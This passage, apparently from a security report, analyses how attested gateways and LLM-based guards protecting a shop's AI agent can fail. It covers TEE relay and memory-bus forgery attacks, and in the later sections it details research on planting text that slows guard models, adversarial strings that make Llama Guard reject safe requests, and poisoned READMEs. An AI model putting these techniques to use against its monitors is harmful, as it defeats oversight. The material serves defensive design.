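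The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. It entered the public catalog of security flaws as CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. One vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn in July, and the company Privasys moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake in September. According to the researchers, products from Edgeless Systems and Meta remained vulnerable that month. Their account is a working draft, but Cocos AI, one of the affected vendors, acknowledges in *TLS and TEEs* that its own product was open to relay.

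The flaw's severity depends on how easily a private key can leak from a TEE. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that if the report contains the server's certificate, a relay attack needs a leaked key, and that an attacker would normally need physical access to get one. This argument sets aside bugs in the gateway's software. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also point to faulty random numbers, which can make a private key predictable. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could signal success while returning numbers that weren't random enough, although nobody has shown that this broke an attested connection. Van Lare (2026) stresses in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in how products bind evidence to a connection, not in the hardware. He works for a company that sells an alternative, but the formal analysis supports him on this point.

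When attestation runs after the handshake, the connection is briefly open before the client has verified the server, so the client must hold back its data until verification succeeds. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a client-side gate that lets the first handshake message out, holds everything after it while attestation runs, and drops the held messages if attestation fails.

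### Why load balancers break the binding

Many websites put a load balancer in front of their servers to spread the work. It often ends the customer's TLS connection, reads the request, and opens a second connection to one of the servers. The customer then sees the load balancer's public key, but the gateway's report contains a hash of the gateway's key, so the comparison fails even without an attack. Web firewalls and content delivery networks, which store copies of a site close to its visitors, often cause the same problem. Spina and colleagues say that this affects most real deployments.

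They describe three ways around it:

- The shop can use a simpler load balancer that forwards the encrypted connection without opening it. It can no longer choose a server according to the web address in the request, but customers can check the gateway's key directly.
- The customer's software and the gateway can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and bind the attestation to that one. Some companies already do this, but no standard exists.
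- The shop can attest the load balancer too. The customer must then trust it to pass messages on unchanged.

The same problem can arise inside the shop's network if a proxy terminates the connection between the gateway and the key service. The payment key is safer in that case because only the attested gateway can decrypt it.

### Attacks on the memory bus

All of this depends on a report's signature being genuine. In 2025, academic teams published three attacks that undermined this assumption on Intel and AMD servers. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

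TEEs encrypt the data they keep in memory, but current server TEEs do it deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer without the encryption key can still learn something from the repetition. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers didn't have this weakness. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), the change came with an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Server TEEs also lost the protection that detects when somebody changes encrypted data or puts back an old copy.

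| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, which is newer |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the device does | Redirects memory accesses | Observes memory traffic | Observes memory traffic |
| Equipment | Under 50 euros | Second-hand electronics | Under $1,000 |
| Signing keys | Attackers can use it against Intel attestation keys | Intel attestation key extracted | Intel key that certifies other attestation keys extracted; on AMD, only a key belonging to software inside the TEE |

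All three attacks need physical access to the server, which KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on Battering RAM, describes as limited access to the motherboard. Battering RAM can start long after its interposer is installed. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the interposer turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch", so an inspection of the machine's behavior at startup could find nothing wrong. Battering RAM can corrupt encrypted memory or put back old contents, so it could in principle change a refund limit after the gateway has loaded it.

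The WireTap team told The Hacker News that a stolen attestation key lets anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took up to 45 minutes.

TEE.fail showed that attestation can also be forged on newer machines. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system, which an operator already has. They extracted a key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated "UpToDate", its best status. With that key, they could sign reports for SGX or TDX software running without any TEE.

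One of their demonstrations closely resembles the shop's situation. They ran a web interface for a language model without TEE protection, and it still passed attestation for both the processor and the NVIDIA GPU. Without breaking the GPU, they passed off a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. Spina and colleagues propose deriving the GPU's nonce from the one used for the processor, which would stop an attacker from reusing an old GPU report. But an operator who can already forge the processor's report could send the new nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and relay the answer.

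An attacker can sometimes steal secrets without forging a report. Chuang and colleagues also read a private key from the memory of Secret, a blockchain system with a market value of $57 million, and used it to obtain the master key that protects the whole network's data. Even if the shop's gateway were the approved version, with the right policy and a genuine report, a similar attack might still read the payment key from its memory.

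### What the chip makers said

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to resist. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel lists two generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected by the new attack, and maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update (a change to a processor's built-in instructions) can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published a comparable advisory, although SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys could compromise its GPU protections.

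Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail has a CVE number, because the chip makers treat these attacks as out of scope. A company that checks its servers only against the CVE catalog would miss both, even if its servers were vulnerable.

An attacker doesn't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. The processor derives its attestation key from this secret and its firmware version. Someone who has the secret could presumably produce the key for a newer firmware version than the machine is running. A verifier that requires updated firmware might then accept a machine that hasn't been updated. On Milan machines, a remote administrator may therefore be as dangerous as an attacker with physical access.

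### When the operator is the suspect

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud provider. If the shop rents its server from a large provider and mainly worries about hackers or a single rogue administrator, the provider's locks, cameras and staff procedures make it hard for anyone to fit a device to the right machine unnoticed. The TEE still protects the shop against an attacker who controls the host's software.

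The position is much less useful to someone who suspects the hardware's owner. If the shop owns its server, a regulator may want proof that the gateway enforces the $200 limit. Given time alone with the machine, the shop's operator can extract its signing key and then start a gateway with a $2,000 limit on an ordinary server. When the regulator sends a nonce, the operator signs a report containing the nonce, the approved hashes and the public key of the ordinary server's connection. The signature traces back to Intel, the measurements match, and the transport binding is correct because the report contains the connection's real key. Only another kind of evidence, such as a known-answer test that looks like an ordinary request, might reveal the higher limit.

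Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in real systems. Chip makers design server TEEs for data centers and rely on the operator for physical security, but many blockchain projects use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some let anyone join with a machine at home if it passes attestation. At BuilderNet, which handles millions of dollars a month, the researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection.

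MITRE's draft has a milder version of this problem. Its adversaries include the cloud provider's own staff, but it leaves physical attacks to the provider's security controls. The relying party must therefore trust the provider's physical security even though it doesn't trust the provider's administrators.

A third party can help by hosting the hardware. The proof-of-guardrail tests ran on Amazon's servers, where the developer under suspicion could not reach the memory. A regulator could similarly require the shop to run its gateway on a large provider's machines, assuming the provider has no reason to help the shop cheat. A company that runs its guards in its own data centers doesn't have this option in the same way, because the regulator wants to check the owner of the hardware.

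### Three kinds of trust anchor

Besides checking the chip's signature directly or accepting the cloud provider's token, a relying party can use a service run by the chip maker. Spina and colleagues call these three options types of trust anchor, and each asks the relying party to believe something different:

| Type | How the evidence arrives | What the relying party must believe |
|---|---|---|
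| A: silicon-rooted | A certificate chain leads directly to the chip maker's public root certificate | The chip maker certifies only genuine chips, and the signing key is still secret |
| B: provider-mediated | The cloud provider checks some or all of the evidence and usually returns a signed token | All of the above, and the provider reports its checks honestly |
| C: vendor-service-mediated | The chip maker runs an online service that issues the chain or token | The same as for type A, and the chip maker runs its service honestly |

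A single server for AI work might have a type A anchor for its processor and a type C anchor for its GPU, so its operator should disclose the anchor type for each piece of evidence.

Spina and colleagues don't rank the types, because relying parties have different concerns. A shop that already depends on its cloud provider can reasonably accept all three types, a stance they call provider-inclusive. A customer of the shop didn't choose the provider and may know nothing about it, so the draft's default for end users is provider-independent, accepting only type A. A bank might take a position between these two, accepting its provider's tokens but refusing the chip maker's online service.

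Verifying a report with a type A anchor doesn't require the provider, but the machine's security still depends on the provider. If the provider's staff extracted a signing key, they could give a customer who accepts only type A evidence a forged report with a valid certificate chain. The term "provider-independent" is therefore misleading for hardware that the provider can open. A type B anchor can be the better choice for a regulator who suspects the shop but trusts the provider, if the provider's service also confirms that the machine is one of its own.

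### Revoking keys and updating firmware

When a signing key leaks, the chip maker can revoke it, and verifiers that check the revocation list will then reject reports signed with it. But someone has to discover the leak first. An operator who extracts a key in private has no reason to tell anyone, and reports forged with that key look the same as real ones.

Revocation also takes time. Sakurai notes that somebody must report the compromise to the chip maker, which may be slow to act. A verifier that downloads the revocation list once a day could keep accepting a revoked key for almost another day. The shop also has to worry about machines it doesn't own. IETF's draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) explains that in a diversion attack, the attacker can use the attestation key of any machine in the world.

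Updates can repair some flaws. *SGX.fail*, an older study, describes how Intel can respond to a break in SGX with new microcode and a recovery procedure. Relying parties can then refuse machines that lack evidence of the update. This helps against side-channel attacks, in which a program extracts secrets indirectly, for example from another customer's software on the same processor. Spina and colleagues require a minimum firmware version partly for this reason, but they accept that undiscovered side channels remain a risk.

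Requiring a minimum version wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, because the machine was already fully updated and no available update fixes its memory encryption. Changing the encryption would take new processors, and Chuang and colleagues say that protecting large memories without this weakness still needs research.

### Proving where a machine is

Since the memory-bus attacks need physical access, a relying party could accept only machines in places it trusts. A simple way to do this is to keep a list of approved processors. Each processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the chip maker's certificate for it.

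Sakurai's TEE Anchor turns this list into certificates. An organization that manages a set of servers signs a certificate for each processor's identifier. The verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in it with the one in the organization's certificate. A report forged with a key stolen from a computer outside the organization fails this comparison, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that computer's processor. In tests on an Intel TDX server, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The organization can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

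The check still needs transport binding. An attacker could rent a genuine machine from the approved provider, start the approved gateway on it, and relay its report to a customer. The processor's identifier would match the provider's certificate, and the customer could tell only from the public key in the report that they were connected to a different machine.

Several other methods exist:

- AMD can give a cloud provider its own signing key for attestation reports, so that a report shows which provider runs the machine. This works only with SEV-SNP and seems to be open only to cloud providers.
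- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner vouch for a machine, much as TEE Anchor does, but only with SGX and TDX.
- Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. The TPM's quote takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds a second device that an attacker could target.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of processors and their locations, and its members vote on additions. Its evidence can include a visit by a member who sees the machine.

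Most of these depend on the word of the organization that runs the machine. If the shop itself certifies that its server is in a secure room, a regulator who suspects the shop learns nothing from the certificate. The regulator would need a certificate from a provider it trusts, or the alliance's approach, which costs more but uses witnesses who don't work for the operator.

If the provider sells an old server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the buyer gets a machine that still appears to be in the provider's data center. An attacker could also extract a server's signing key before the provider buys the server, and the provider would then unknowingly certify a machine whose key the attacker already has. Sakurai leaves such supply-chain attacks outside the threat model, but suggests that organizations reset a machine's attestation identity when they install it, if the hardware allows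 it.

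## What can denial of service still do?

An attacker who can't forge the gateway's evidence may still be able to mount a denial-of-service attack, which keeps the gateway from working for legitimate users. If an operator shuts down the gateway's machine, the gateway's reports stop and its lease runs out, so the shop soon learns that it has no guard. But attestation can't restart the machine, and the framework of Spina and colleagues doesn't cover such attacks.

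What an attacker gains from this depends on whether the shop fails open or fails closed.

### One overload, two outcomes

In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both settings under the same attack. They built a small online store and gave an agent ten tasks, such as searching for products and checking out. WebGuard, a guard that uses a language model, reviewed each action. The researchers hid text in the store's pages that made WebGuard write a much longer analysis before each verdict, which raised the average time per step from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds.

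They repeated the attack with a limit of 30 seconds per check:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, and the system allows the action after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, and the system blocks the action after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the system failed open, ten of the guard's checks timed out on a task in which the agent filled in payment details and submitted an order. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions.

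If completed tasks are the only measure, an agent whose guard fails open under attack does better than one that isn't attacked. Zhou and colleagues explain that the guard wrongly blocks some legitimate actions, so skipping it helps the agent finish. The difference could also be chance, since it is only one task out of ten.

The shop faces the same choice when its classifier is slow. If the check fails open, an attacker can overload the classifier so that a reply containing another customer's address goes out unchecked. If it fails closed, an attacker who only wants to hurt the shop can stop its replies without touching the mail server.

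### Making a guard slow

This attack works best on guards that reason in writing before they answer. The $200 rule takes about the same time whatever an email contains. ShieldAgent, a guard trained to give short answers, also resisted planted text. To slow it from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds per action, Zhou and colleagues also had to force it to keep writing past its normal stopping point. An outsider who can only send emails usually can't do that.

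Guards that write freely did much worse. The researchers developed their attack text on one open model and tried it on eight models acting as guards. It made the guards' analyses 13 to 63 times longer. Some of those models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

Six earlier attacks lengthened a guard's analysis by only 11% to 20%. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems, also covers two of these six, OverThink and ReasoningBomb. OverThink plants documents for a model to look up, and ReasoningBomb sends prompts to the model directly. Zhou and colleagues argue that such attacks fail against guards because they give the model an unrelated problem to solve, and a guard only inspects the problem.

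One slow check can delay every other agent that shares the guard. In a test with four agents and a single guard, one poisoned agent took up more than 12 minutes of the guard's time. The other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the group's throughput fell by 23.3%.

Planted text can also affect every later session until somebody removes it. In tests on coding agents, the researchers put it in a project's README file, which agents read at the start of each session. They estimate that the security checks for a typical task would then take over 59 minutes instead of about 138 seconds.

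The researchers found no good defense. A filter for hostile instructions gave their attack text a score below 0.001, where 1 means a certain attack. Limiting the length of the guard's analysis still leaves the store to choose between failing open and failing closed. The researchers also warn that more capable models may produce longer analyses, but their results are mixed. In the online store, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, became 6.9 times slower, while GPT-4o mini became 27.6 times slower.

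### Making a guard refuse everything

An attacker can also make the guard reject legitimate requests without slowing it down. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) assumed that an attacker could add a short string to a user's prompt template, for example through a flaw in the user's software. Because anyone can download Llama Guard 3, the attacker could use its weights to search for a string that triggers it. Strings of about 30 characters made it reject over 97% of safe requests.

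Without access to the weights, the best attack on Llama Guard 3 still succeeded 87% of the time, but attacks on GPT-4o succeeded less than 16% of the time. Two existing defenses weakened the attack, but with them the guard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of safe ones.

At the shop, the danger is in text that many replies share. A customer who emails a string that triggers a block can at most block replies that quote it, but somebody who adds the string to the standard signature could block every reply the shop sends.

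The newer slowdown attack can also have this effect. In the coding tests by Zhou and colleagues, the guard rated no action as high-risk before the attack. Afterwards, it gave legitimate work medium and high risk ratings, which would have blocked that work.

### Other services an attacker could disable

The gateway depends on several other services, and some are easier to reach than the gateway itself.

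| Target | How it could fail | Effect if the shop fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway process | The host stops it, or it runs out of memory | All tool calls stop |
| Classifier | Planted text or heavy traffic slows it | Replies wait or stop |
| Verifier | A flood of false reports keeps it busy checking signatures | New gateways can't start, and running ones lose approval when their results expire |
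| Certificate and revocation services | The chip maker's website goes down, or somebody blocks the route to it | The verifier can't tell whether a signing key is still valid |
| Clock | Somebody sets it forward | Fresh results look expired |
| Policy store | Somebody deletes or corrupts the policy file | The gateway can't restart |

If the verifier fails open, accepting reports when it can't download the latest revocation list, an attacker with a revoked key can block the download and keep using the key. The verifier could instead use a stored list for up to a day to tolerate short outages, but it would miss any keys revoked since the list was downloaded. Setting a clock back creates a similar weakness by making expired results look current.

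### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Guards also fail without an attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software with a sensor that monitors Windows machines from inside the kernel. On July 19, 2024, it released an update to the sensor's configuration, which its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as regular. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million Windows systems entered reboot loops.

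CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a rule in the update that examined the 21st item in a list of inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's validation program approved the file because it was also written for 21 inputs. Earlier rules and tests had accepted any value for the 21st item, so they had never exposed the mismatch.

The sensor loaded the file without crashing. The next time Windows reported a communication between programs, the sensor applied the new rule and crashed when it tried to read an item that didn't exist.

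A startup check that ended when the file loaded would have passed, and the file's hash would have matched because CrowdStrike had approved the file. A known-answer test would have exposed the fault only if it used the new rule. The shop should therefore test every rule in a new policy file before the gateway applies the file to real calls.

CrowdStrike's guard did more damage because it ran in the kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Its driver also loads early in the boot process, so restarting could bring the fault back. If the shop's gateway crashes on its own machine, refunds stop but the shop's other computers keep working.

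CrowdStrike has since made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. The company also tests each new set of rules and releases it to a few machines first, so a fault missed in testing should affect fewer customers.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. One filter, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from an automated program rather than a person. The model needs a file that lists the traits, or features, it uses, and Cloudflare generated a new copy every five minutes.

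Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that Cloudflare's proxy software could hold.

Two versions of the proxy were in use. The newer one stopped with an error, so visitors got error pages. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, observed from outside that errors had replaced the usual page that tests whether a visitor is human. The older version raised no error but gave every request a score of zero. This would have made sites that used the score to block bots turn away many real visitors, but it didn't affect sites that didn't use the score.

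The older version's failure would be more dangerous at the shop, where the classifier gives high scores to replies that may leak data. If the gateway used zero whenever the classifier failed to load, every reply would pass. A rule to fail closed on errors wouldn't help, because the zero wouldn't raise an error, so the gateway should treat a missing score as an error. The classifier's known-answer tests would also catch this fault, because one of them is a reply it must block.

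The newer version detected that the file was too large, but it stopped working when it could have kept using the previous file. Cloudflare fixed the problem by distributing an earlier file and restarting the proxy. Most traffic was flowing again at 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began.

The failure was also hard to diagnose. At first, only some database servers produced the bad file, so the network kept recovering and failing as good and bad copies arrived. Engineers initially suspected an attack. An operator whose guard fails intermittently may also be unable to tell an attack from a fault, so the rules for responding should work for both.

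### The pressure to fail open

At 13:05, during the outage, Cloudflare's engineers switched two services from the failing proxy to an older version of it. One was Access, which controls who can log in to companies' applications. Errors fell, and Prince mentions no harm from the change. At the shop, an engineer under the same pressure might give the payment key to last month's version of the gateway, or directly to the agent.

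Microsoft defended failing closed in its toolkit partly because people notice a blocked action sooner than a wrongly allowed one. That is also why managers are tempted to change the setting. If the gateway fails three times in a month, for two hours each, and the shop normally makes 50 refunds an hour, 300 customers have to wait. If nobody tried to steal anything during those six hours, failing open would seem harmless. The manager might switch to failing open "until the gateway is fixed" and then forget to switch back.

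An attacker who can slow the gateway can cause outages until the shop loosens the setting, then send the harmful request during the next outage.

An organisation can respond to repeated outages without loosening its guard. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes a second failure, less than three weeks after the first, that affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare attributes it to configuration changes meant to protect customers from a newly found software flaw. The company then worked for more than two quarters to make configuration changes safer, limit the effects of failures and revise its "break glass" procedures for emergency access. It reported in 2026 that it had finished this work.

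The shop should also write its emergency procedure in advance. The procedure could require two people to approve each exception, list the actions allowed and set the exception to expire after an hour. The procedure must not depend on the system that has failed. During the November outage, most of Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to the dashboard that controls their settings, because the login page used another Cloudflare service that was down.

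### How much downtime should the shop expect?

Suppose that refunds need the gateway, the verifier and the key service at every moment, and that each works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are working is:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.997

A year has 8,760 hours, so the shop would be without refunds for about 26 hours a year, even though each service is down for less than nine.

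A replica is a second copy that takes over when the first fails. If the two copies fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. This assumes that the switch from one copy to the other is instant and always works.

| Arrangement | Share of the time that refunds work | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each service | 99.7% | 26 hours |
| Two gateways, one verifier, one key service | 99.8% | 17.5 hours |
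| Two copies of each service | 99.9997% | 95 seconds |
| Two copies of each, and one bad policy file a year that stops both gateways for three hours | 99.97% | 3 hours |

The last row shows how much the calculation depends on the gateways failing independently. Both gateways load the same policy file, so a file that crashes one also crashes the other. Cloudflare's bad feature file reached all of its machines around the world. The shop should give a new policy to one gateway first and update the other only after the first has handled real calls.

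Replicas are also weak against a deliberate attack, because an email that slows one classifier will slow an identical copy. A different model might not slow down, but the shop would then have to test and approve two classifiers.

Leases reduce this downtime. If the verifier fails while the gateway still has a valid result, refunds continue until the result expires. Similarly, during Cloudflare's outage, most new logins to Access failed, but people who had already logged in could continue.

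### Rate limits and time limits

A rate limit caps how many requests each sender can make. To see why this matters, suppose that a guard can run ten checks at once. It has no room left when:

new checks per second × seconds per check = 10

When WebGuard takes its normal 1.28 seconds per check, that takes about 469 checks a minute. When each poisoned check takes 35.28 seconds, 17 a minute are enough. If the shop stops each check after five seconds, an attacker needs 120 a minute, but the gateway then needs a rule for handling unfinished checks.

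The shop could allow each customer only one check at a time, so an attacker would need ten accounts to fill all ten places. This doesn't help if the planted text is on a web page that the agent reads for many customers, because the slow checks would then count against innocent people.

The gateway should also apply its fast rules first. For example, it can immediately refuse a refund over $200 that has no human approval, without running a slow check. The Strands Agents documentation for Microsoft's toolkit describes another fast rule. The integration counts calls to each tool, and the sample policy allows an agent to send email only while its count is below five.

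Limits matter during recovery too. When Cloudflare restored its feature file, a backlog of login attempts and repeated retries overwhelmed the dashboard, which worked poorly for another 50 minutes. A company's gateways could overwhelm the verifier in the same way if many of them contacted it the moment it came back. Each gateway should wait a random time before retrying, and wait longer after each failure.

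### Cached verdicts and the last good policy

The gateway could store a verdict and reuse it when the same call arrives again. This works for a call such as looking up the shop's opening hours, but not for a refund, because the agent could repeat an approved $199 refund 50 times. Each stored verdict also needs an expiry time and the hash of the policy that produced it, so that a policy change cancels it.

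Keeping the last good policy would have prevented much of Cloudflare's outage. The gateway should also run the known-answer tests when it reloads its policy, using a separate process to test the new file. If the file is too large, fails a test or crashes that process, the gateway should keep the old rules. But an attacker who knows that the old policy has a gap could damage the new one to keep the old one in use. The gateway should fall back only to a policy that the security team still approves. If the old policy had a serious flaw, the gateway may have to stop.

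### A reduced mode

When no approved guard is available, the shop could still let the agent perform a few harmless actions. The agent might look up orders and draft replies for employees to send later, but it would have no way to issue refunds or send mail.

The main gateway can't enforce reduced mode if it has crashed. The shop needs a second, simpler gateway with a fixed list of permitted calls, no classifier, and a database password that allows only reading. This second gateway should pass its own startup check before the shop needs it. Because an attacker may cause an outage to force the shop into reduced mode, that mode must never permit an action that the main gateway would refuse.

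An action that is harmless alone can also be harmful when combined with others. For example, looking up an order reveals a customer's address, so the agent should have no other route, such as a web browser, for passing the address on.

Cloudflare's email filter used a less strict reduced mode. During the outage, it lost access to a source of sender reputation data but continued to process and deliver mail with less accurate spam detection. Prince reports no critical effect on customers. Less accurate detection may be acceptable for spam, but the shop's classifier protects personal data, and customers can't take back an address that the shop has sent to a stranger.

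For robots, stopping or waiting can itself be dangerous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI models to turn images and instructions into movements, warns that a slow safety check can cause the collisions it was meant to prevent. It describes a design in which a fast loop enforces physical limits and a slow loop checks whether the robot's behavior makes sense. If the slow loop stops responding, the fast loop could still steer the robot to a safe position. Spina and colleagues give a related warning that collecting attestation evidence must not delay the software that controls industrial machinery.
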